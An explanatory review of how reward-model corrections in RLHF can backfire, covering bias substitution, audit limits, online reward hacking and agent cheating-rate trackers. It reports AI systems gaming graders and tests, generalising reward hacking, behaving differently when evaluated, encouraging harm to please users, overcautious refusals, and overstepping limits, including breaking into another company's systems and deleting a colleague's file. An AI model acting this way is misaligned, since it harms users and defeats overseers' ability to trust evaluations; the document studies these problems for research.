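Three mismatched reward models are too few to establish a general rule about lineage. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 7B improved after training against the earlier Skywork model, even though that model came from the Llama family.

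Later studies also found that benchmarks predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their setup made the gain easier to predict than a public benchmark would, because they measured accuracy on the prompts used for training and used the same stand-in for the true reward to evaluate both the reward models and the policies.

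A modified version of accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour those responses. It usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models adapt to individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two other benchmarks did worse. So the strong result for best-of-n selection may not hold when preferences differ between people.

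*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability, even after adjusting for style. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily produce policies with better ArenaHard scores, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the largest one.

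## Can removing one bias create another?

Removing one bias from a reward model can lead a policy to exploit another, because features of a response tend to occur together. If long answers usually contain hedging, for example, a bonus for length also discourages overconfidence, and removing the bonus lets overconfidence grow. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect it, and they produced a likely case in a language model. It is unclear how common the problem is, because none of the 30 published works they surveyed reported the measurements needed to rule it out.

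### Where developers measure a correction and where it acts

The audit distribution is the set of prompts and responses, such as a benchmark or a sample of preference data, on which developers measure a bias and check their correction. The policy-induced distribution is the set that results when a policy trained on the reward answers the prompts.

In the simplest correction that Lamparth and colleagues study, developers fit the scores on the audit distribution as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as length and confidence, then subtract the length term (the weight on length times the length) from every score. Repeating the fit on the same responses always gives a length weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so this check will pass regardless of how the policy later behaves.

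An invented example with two features shows what can go wrong. Suppose that under the reference policy, length and expressed confidence each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward model's score is length + confidence, although neither makes an answer better, and β is 1. By the formula for the best policy, training moves the average features by

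covariance matrix × reward weights / β.

Each feature therefore moves by its own weight minus half the weight on the other feature.

| Reward | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Confidence only | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 |

The correction stops answers from getting longer, but it doubles the rise in confidence, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had favoured long, hedged answers, which offset half of the pull towards confidence. The corrected reward is no stronger overall, since its scores have a variance of 1 under the reference policy before and after the correction.

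The sign of the correlation matters. If the correlation were +0.5, removing length would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0, which would be a welcome side effect. If it were zero, confidence would rise by 1.0 in both cases.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The scores came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, minus a penalty for length:

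reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where a token is a word or part of a word. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and trained every policy for 600 steps at β = 0.02.

They then tested the policies on TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA asks factual questions, and the policy had to answer in its own words and state the probability that it was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

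| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUC (chance that a right answer has the higher confidence) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

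With the penalty at λ = 8, the policy was more confident, less often right and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The changes at λ = 4 were at or near the edge of statistical significance. Training without a penalty hardly changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds length, while the reward model favoured confident wording. Leng and colleagues had found the same preference in other reward models.

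This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so most of the extra overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. A preference for confident wording explains why a policy would sound surer, but it explains less clearly why the policy would get more facts wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test directly whether the policy had come to depend more on confidence for its reward, or whether it refused more questions. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 29% to 52%.

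The penalty also did more than cancel a bias. Without it, responses grew by only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens may have limited the growth. With λ = 8, they were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The researchers fixed the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias, and a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

It is hard to predict which feature will change. Separately, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that penalising length could make a policy more sycophantic. But in the GRPO experiment, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it. The original policy already did so 65% of the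 time, which may have left little room for an increase.

Other studies they cite report different results. Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of length penalty with other policies and another reward model, and the remaining reward hacking consisted of overcautious refusals. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy optimised to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. In that case, correcting one bias might reduce both.

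### From penalties to balanced data

The GRPO experiment added a penalty to the reward, whereas balancing changes the pairs the reward model learns from. Both affect the policy only through the resulting scores. If balancing removed the weight on length in the two-feature example and left the weight on confidence unchanged, the best policy would change in exactly the same way.

But retraining a reward model can also change how much weight it gives to confidence. That weight might rise because a model that can no longer predict the labels from length may rely more on other cues. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies of supervised learning in which suppressing one misleading cue had this effect. But the weight might fall if the new pairs also break the link between confidence and the labels. RRM's added pairs balance every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, which should include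 a generally confident tone. So these pairs should leave a policy fewer biases to exploit than pairs that balance length alone.

Some evidence suggests that curating training data can overcorrect a bias. *One Bias After Another* found that some recent reward models score longer responses lower, which makes them worse at preferring a long, correct math solution to a short, wrong one. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to how developers curated the training data for length.

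In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a reward model on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. The policy trained with it gave more concise and focused answers. This is evidence that balancing the training pairs can correct the targeted bias in a policy's behaviour, although concise answers can also be overconfident.

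### Outcomes that look the same in an audit

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. They check whether the average true reward changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the one the developers targeted changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
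|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would raise the true reward. Or the feature may actually improve responses, as length does when an explanation needs detail, in which case even a weak correction does harm. Developers can tell these cases apart by trying several strengths and measuring the true reward at each.

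The classification treats a fall in another spurious feature the same as a rise. A length correction that improved the answers and also reduced the policy's flattery would count as a contaminated success, though most developers would be pleased with it.

To prove that an audit can't distinguish the outcomes, Lamparth and colleagues add a third feature, quality, which alone determines the true reward. The reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the audit data, but under the reference policy length may be correlated with the other two. At β = 1, removing length changes the average of each remaining feature by minus that feature's correlation with length. The following table adapts their construction so that the correlation between length and confidence has the same sign as in the earlier example.

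| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the reference policy. The audit data, reward model, correction and true reward are the same in all of them, so any score calculated from the audit data is also the same, whether it measures accuracy, confidence calibration or correlation with length. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the data. Adding test pairs for more biases wouldn't help, because the larger audit would still contain no information about the reference policy.

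The theorem shows that an audit must be wrong in some cases, but not how often. The result also depends on the audit data differing from the reference policy's responses. Developers who audit samples from their own reference policy, and know β, can weight each sample by exp(score / β) to estimate how the best policy will behave. This estimate becomes unreliable when training makes rare responses common, because the samples may not include them.

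Audit scores can be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) on ten reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy results was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

A second theorem shows that developers can always identify the outcome if they measure the features and the true reward on responses from both the policy trained on the original reward and the policy trained on the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what developers should report.

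Both theorems assume that each prompt gets a single response, that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, and that scores and feature values are bounded. No feature on the list may be redundant, and each must be able to vary while the others stay the same. This last condition is only roughly true of text, since a five-word answer can't contain 50 bullet points. Developers must also know which features are spurious and have some way to measure the true reward. The classification uses only averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its prompts and equally underconfident on the rest.

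Lamparth and colleagues expect the limits on audits to apply to corrections made through the data or the training loss in direct preference optimization, but they don't prove it. The remedy does apply to these corrections, because it only requires comparing two policies.

The choice of audit data can also change the outcome, because developers calculate the correction from it. In one simulation, the score depended on response length and its square. The same procedure raised the true reward by 0.14 with one audit set and lowered it by 0.10 with another that had longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a correction from at least two audit sets, such as one labelled by people and one by language models, and comparing the resulting policies.

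### Two length corrections retested

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for length. Huang and colleagues' method subtracts the average score for responses of similar length. The method from *One Bias After Another* removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation of a response. Lamparth and Fein also co-wrote that paper, so the comparison includes a method of their own.

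Five reward models each chose the best of 64 responses from Llama 3.2 1B to prompts from AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation within a prompt went from 0.09, a mild preference for longer answers, to −0.23, a stronger preference for shorter ones.

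The two measurements can disagree because the pooled correlation includes differences between prompts. Suppose answers to one prompt average 100 words and 1 point, and answers to another average 300 words and 3 points, but length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. A pooled correction subtracts about a point per 100 words, so it penalises the longer answers to each prompt. A policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given, so the correction has introduced a bias towards shorter answers.

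The effect on the chosen responses was small. Responses chosen after Huang and colleagues' correction won 48.2% to 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with those chosen by the uncorrected reward models. They did significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others. The method from *One Bias After Another* won 51.5% to 54.4% of the AlpacaEval comparisons with four reward models, but 46.2% with the fifth.

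These results show that a correction can pass a pooled check and still make a reward model choose worse responses. They don't show that one bias replaced another, because the researchers didn't measure other spurious features, such as confidence, in the chosen responses. The researchers also tested Huang and colleagues' correction at only one strength. Huang and colleagues found gains with direct preference optimization, which suggests that the correction can help in some settings.

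### What the published evidence leaves open

Of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the retest. Another 12 measured an improvement in a policy's behaviour but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 measured whether correcting a bias made the policy more confident.

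These findings don't show that most corrections fail. By the definitions above, a rise in true reward rules out both overcorrection and harmful substitution, and even a contaminated success is an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues still consider harmful substitution compatible with the 12 favourable results, which is reasonable if the reported improvement isn't a reliable measure of true reward. For example, an AI judge biased towards confident answers could give a higher win rate to a policy that had become overconfident.

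Some newer corrections also reportedly produce better policies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) uses a small extra model to learn how scores vary with length, and reports higher length-adjusted win rates and less verbose answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li et al., 2026) tests its method on length, sycophancy and format biases, and reports better performance on a range of benchmarks after RLHF. Correcting several biases leaves fewer for a policy to exploit, but better overall performance can't show whether a bias outside the tested set has grown.

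Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a correction test the corrected reward model with best-of-n selection or a short training run, and report changes in true reward and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These researchers should repeat the test with at least two reference policies of different origins, because the outcome can depend on the policy. They should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, since a change of scale acts like a change in β and could be mistaken for the effect of removing the bias.

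Developers still have to choose the features in advance. Nobody would have thought to track the word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' short stories before the policy started using it. Longer lists catch more side effects but also produce more false alarms. If a developer tests 20 unaffected features independently at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

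Automated searches can suggest features to track. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in the same Skywork reward model that the GRPO experiment used. Of 17 candidate features, 10 received favourable scores from the reward model but unfavourable ones from a language-model judge, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. Developers would still have to train a policy to find out whether it exploits any of them. The search didn't measure expressed confidence, the feature that increased when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

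## Does good behaviour learned offline survive online learning?

Good behaviour learned offline can survive online learning, but whether it does depends heavily on what the later tasks reward. A policy usually starts online learning with behaviours such as refusing dangerous requests or advising caution. Calibrating one reward model can't guarantee that those behaviours last, because the later rewards may come from another reward model, from users or from automatic tests.

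### Starting from a cautious policy

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper, that policies that stayed closer to their reference policy offline exploited a reward model more online. Developers might expect the reverse, since the responses of such policies should resemble those the reward model learned from. The researchers trained Qwen3 14B by direct preference optimization at three values of β, where a higher β holds the policy closer to its reference, then trained each of the three policies online on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

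To measure hacking, they divided each reward by its size at the start of online training and took the difference:

gap = proxy reward / starting proxy reward − true reward / starting true reward.

Cumulative hacking is the sum of this gap over the run, counting only the times when it is positive.

| Offline β | Cumulative hacking | Disagreement between the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
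| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, the reward models disagree more about this narrow set, and online training exploits their disagreement.

The evidence for this is very weak. The paper calls the trend statistically significant, but three values have only six possible orders, so a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. The paper also gives a single figure for each β, with no margin of error.

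The measurements don't support the explanation either. Before online training, entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is, was about 0.81 to 0.82 for all three policies. During online training, the most cautious policy's output became slightly more varied. Disagreement between the reward models rose with β, but mostly between the first and second settings, whereas hacking rose mostly between the second and third.

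The mathematics has a similar problem, because Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as β rises but derive the opposite in their proof. In the earlier example of two equally common responses whose scores differ by a point, the best policy gives the better one 96% of the time at β = 0.31 but only 60% at β = 2.379, so a higher β leaves more variety. If the reference policy strongly favours one response, raising β can increase or decrease entropy.

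Two choices in the experiment make the totals hard to interpret. First, the KL penalty during online training also scaled with β, so the policies differed in more than their offline training. Second, the gap compares how much each reward grew relative to its starting value. It fell as low as −3 million for the least cautious policy, probably because that policy got no answers right in the first batch and the formula then divided by almost zero. A later batch with about a third of its answers right would be enough to produce that number. A negative gap means the true reward grew more than the proxy did, relative to where each started, which is the reverse of reward hacking. The gap was negative for most of the training, so the totals in the table come from the rest of it.

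The paper's claim is therefore only a hypothesis, though a reasonable one to test. A policy can stay near the reference policy and still move to where a particular reward model is inaccurate, especially if that reward model was trained on different data. A better test would use the same online penalty for every policy, repeat each run several times and report plain accuracy.

### Safety training under a later reward

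Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families. They trained each model by reinforcement learning in three simulated environments, with three random seeds. Another language model simulated the users and scored how satisfied they would be with each reply.

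Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred short-sighted or flattering replies. The rest preferred replies that were good for them. In one exchange, a young person hoping for a modelling career asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot enthusiastically encouraged it. A separate language model rated how harmful the replies were. The researchers measured how much more harmful a policy was to gameable users than to the others, and took the largest difference during training.

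| Environment | Harmful way to please a gameable user | Rank correlation of harm with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk: a therapy chatbot hears about an ongoing problem | Encouraging the problem behaviour | −0.84 |
| Action Advice: a general chatbot hears from someone considering a harmful act for the first time | Encouraging the act | +0.81 |
| Political Question-Answer: a general chatbot discusses politics | Echoing the user's views | +0.72 |

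Larger models were much less harmful in Therapy Talk and much more harmful in the other two environments. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlation came close to Therapy Talk's only after they also described the user's vulnerability in the prompt and removed differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing what a user wants to hear from the user's tone.

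The size of the reward for harm may also have differed between environments. Among replies to gameable users, the harm rating alone explained 65% of the variation in reward in the political environment, 29% in Action Advice and 5% in Therapy Talk. A policy in Therapy Talk could raise its reward harmlessly, for instance by asking the user questions. But these figures cover only the replies that the models produced, so they don't prove that the simulated users rewarded harm less in Therapy Talk.

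To separate the effect of safety training from that of model size, Eshuijs and colleagues ran two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, in Therapy Talk. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of their own size showed little or no harmful exploitation. The earlier training evidently protected the larger chat models there, but chat training covers more than safety, and it may have helped partly by teaching them to follow the instruction to act as a therapist. The main comparison of base and chat models didn't include the other two environments, so it doesn't show that safety training made any model worse.

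The protection may have lasted because online learning can't reinforce a harmful reply that the policy never gives. Gameable users received only 1,500 replies in each run, so a sufficiently rare harmful reply probably never appeared. The protection would be weaker in a longer run or with a training method that searches many replies for the highest-scoring ones.

The protection can also fail late and without warning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model treated both kinds of user alike for the first half of its training in Therapy Talk, then became more harmful towards gameable users than the two smallest Qwen models. This couldn't be predicted from its initial replies, because the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also started with no difference between users and stayed much safer. Most of the safety benchmarks tested didn't predict the outcome either. The clearest exception was a sycophancy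 test, which correlated strongly with harm in Action Advice.

Three of the researchers rated 150 replies, and the judge ranked those replies about as consistently as a person did. But the users were simulated and all the models were small by current standards, so it is unknown which way the effect would go in the largest models.

### How far learned cheating spreads

Online learning can also teach a policy to cheat on tasks with automatic graders, and two Anthropic studies differ on how far the misbehaviour then spreads. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), it spread widely. According to Eshuijs and colleagues' summary, models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's training environments also misbehaved in safety evaluations and realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as did inoculation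 prompting, in which developers tell the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so afterwards.

Misbehaviour spread much less widely in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, by Richard Qi and colleagues (August 2026). According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on many other graded tasks. But when a task had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it its work would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

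The two studies trained different models, so the difference could have several causes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may treat fooling a grader as part of the exercise, and so have no reason to behave badly elsewhere. An earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues offers some support. A model trained to write insecure code went on to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, but this needn't happen if the user in the training examples asks for the code for a cybersecurity class. Inoculation prompting may work for the same reason, because it also gives the model an innocent explanation for what it is learning.

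The choice of model also matters. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, cheating carried over to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. A result from one version of Claude may therefore not hold for other models.

Even the narrower spread is only partly reassuring, because programmers often keep automatic tests next to their code, so an agent can meet something that looks like a grader in everyday work. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a picture of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI notes that several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about their graders during training without special prompting. A reward-seeking policy can consult its own idea of the reward long after training ends, which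 weakens the distinction between being trained by a reward and consulting one.

The blogger Nostalgebraist, whose theory Astral Codex Ten also describes, distinguishes planned cheating from reflexes such as an irritating writing style. The theory is that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, while planned cheating mostly stays confined to graded tasks. It is based on everyday experience with two models rather than an experiment. If it is right, a preference model that overrates padding or flattery can affect almost every conversation, so correcting that model offline is still worthwhile even though the correction does little to reduce cheating on tests.

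### When the test is at fault

A well-balanced preference model can't fix a faulty test. Suppose a coding task is impossible as written, but a program can fool its automatic checker. Every honest attempt scores 0 and every successful cheat scores 1. If a policy makes eight attempts and one cheats successfully, the average score is 0.125. GRPO compares each attempt with this average, so it makes the cheating attempt more likely and the seven honest ones less likely. If none cheats, the scores are all equal and the policy learns nothing, so cheating is the only behaviour that training on this task can reinforce.

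Now suppose developers add a preference model's score to the checker's. The preference model has no known biases, and it scores an honest statement that the task is impossible 0.4 points above the cheat. The cheat still earns 0.6 points more in total. Weighting the preference score more heavily could reverse this, but only if the preference model can detect the cheat, which may be impossible if its input is only the finished program. A rubric judge has the same limit, and a policy can also exploit its biases.

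Such faults are common in benchmarks for AI agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten such benchmarks and found more than 200 flaws, which they sorted into eight recurring patterns. Repairs to four of them cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than a tenth. The team argues that benchmark designers should build in security from the start. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly writes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

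The consequences can reach beyond the test. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score well on a cybersecurity evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune that the models were still pursuing the goal they had been set, but in an unexpected way. More data on which conversational answers people prefer would not have prevented the break-in.

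Fixing the training tasks may help. After similar incidents with its own models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common over time across its released models. It hypothesises that updated training environments caused the decline. Its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as these incidents.

### How often current models cheat

Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the table, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker, and the others come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report from about the start of December 2026.

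| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But Google DeepMind's two Gemini models differ by almost 55 points, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of a model's score. With only 25 scenarios, Gray Swan's choice of scenarios could explain a gap of a few points, but almost certainly not one of 50.

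Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that an agent should respect, as well as raising a proxy reward at the expense of the true one (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker also tests finished models, so it can't show whether a low cheating rate comes from better reward models, better training tasks or something else.

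Even when a model rarely hacks rewards, the remaining cases can be serious. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. A model could therefore cheat less often than its predecessors and still be harder to catch.

The best score in the table, 0.8%, needs particular caution. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, which would make 0.8% too low. But the version of Claude that learned to cheat behaved worse when it could see a grader, so recognising a test could also raise the rate.

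## What should be tested before online learning and corrected during it?

Before training a policy, a team should start with the reward-model checks that take the least work: accuracy on held-out preference pairs, then controlled pairs that test for known biases. It should then try best-of-n selection with an outside judge, followed by a short trial run. The easier checks filter out bad reward models, but the proof about bias substitution means that the team has to train a policy to see what the scores lead to. During the main run, the team will probably also need fresh labels on the policy's own responses.

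### Accuracy and known biases

Accuracy on held-out pairs should be measured separately for each domain. A reward model that is right on 90% of 900 chat pairs and 50% of 100 safety pairs is 86% accurate overall, even though it does no better than chance on safety. Each domain also needs enough pairs to give a precise estimate. An accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about 8 points either way with 100 pairs, and by about 4 points with 400.

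A reward model's accuracy on old test pairs can be misleading. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues describe how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its own batch of data, but only 57.5% of pairs collected that December. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) takes its test pairs from Chatbot Arena, where researchers can collect new votes as language models and people's preferences change.

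Noisy test labels can hide improvements in a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and compared a newly trained reward model with an older one that had not learned from these data. Both models scored 59.0% when the test used one annotator's vote per pair. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the new model scored 70.9% and the old one 66.8%.

Controlled pairs, like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues built for jargon and flattery, can reveal a bias early enough to fix it before training. Meta's reward model favoured English replies to people who wrote in Hindi, so the team collected preference pairs to correct this and added examples to the policy's training data. On a hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, though we can't tell how much of the drop came from correcting the reward model.

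This check covers only the features someone thought to test. The team should also run it on the complete reward that the policy will receive, including any penalties and user ratings, because that total can be flawed even if the preference model is sound.

### Best-of-n selection with an outside judge

Best-of-n selection applies some optimisation pressure without training anything. People who can't see the scores compare the reward model's pick from n responses with an ordinary response to the same prompt. The numbers below are invented.

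| n | Average proxy score of winners | Winners people prefer to an ordinary response | Winners that open by praising the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 50% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 60% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 67% | 18% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 69% | 31% |
| 256 | 2.8 | 63% | 52% |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 54% | 74% |

Judged quality peaks at around n = 64, but the proxy score keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from the proxy score alone. With 200 prompts, a difference between two rows is unlikely to be chance only if it is at least about 9 points. The drop from 69% to 63% could therefore be noise, but the drop to 54% probably isn't. The last column suggests a cause, which the team might notice by reading the winning responses. The team could then build controlled pairs for praise and repair the reward model before training.

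An AI judge that favors flattery might have rated each row of this table higher than the one before, and so might people who enjoy being praised.

Even if judged quality were still rising at n = 1,024, a trained policy could go wrong, because training can move much further from the reference policy. The KL divergence at n = 1,024 is only 5.9. In one study of repeated training, described below, the true reward collapsed at a divergence of about 200. Best-of-n selection would need about 10^87 responses to reach that divergence. The comparison is rough because the two methods differ in how much divergence they produce for a given amount of optimization, but no plausible adjustment would account for so large a difference.

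### A short trial run

In a trial run, the team trains a policy for a fraction of the planned steps and compares saved copies of it with the starting policy. People outside the team should judge quality. The team should track length, confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and also formatting and factual accuracy.

A second reward model can show, with little extra work, when a policy starts to exploit errors in the first. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This method can't reveal errors that both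 halves of the data contain.

Meta missed a similar warning in the twelfth version of its chatbot. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%, and emoji use had also jumped. In a week-long test, engagement among active users was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning sign.

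That threshold rests mainly on one failure among eight releases, so other teams shouldn't copy the number. Engagement is also only a proxy for benefit, since a chatbot can hold people's attention without helping them.

A trial run is weak evidence about what happens after it stops. One of Wang, Hao and colleagues' policies began exploiting its planted bias only at step 478, so a 200-step trial would have ended before the exploitation began.

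### Predicting when hacking will begin

In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva try to predict this point without running the training. They study coding problems where a detector labels every attempt as correct, hacking or other. In the main set of problems, the policy can pass by writing its own, easier tests. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the attempts are hacks.

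SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of the three outcomes, starting from samples of the untrained policy's attempts. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and updates the probabilities. Leaving out some smoothing, the update is

new shift = old shift + rate × (A × old shift + b),

where the shift is the change since the start in the log-odds of a correct or hacking attempt, relative to "other". A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn and how well they were rewarded. Through b, a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the others. SimHack learns these effects from a few real runs, then simulates each planned run 100 times to get a range of likely onsets.

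Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter one under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in problem order, attempts per problem or learning rate.

| Prediction based on | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

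Real runs did worse because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is unreliable. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking never took over and the last step counted as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

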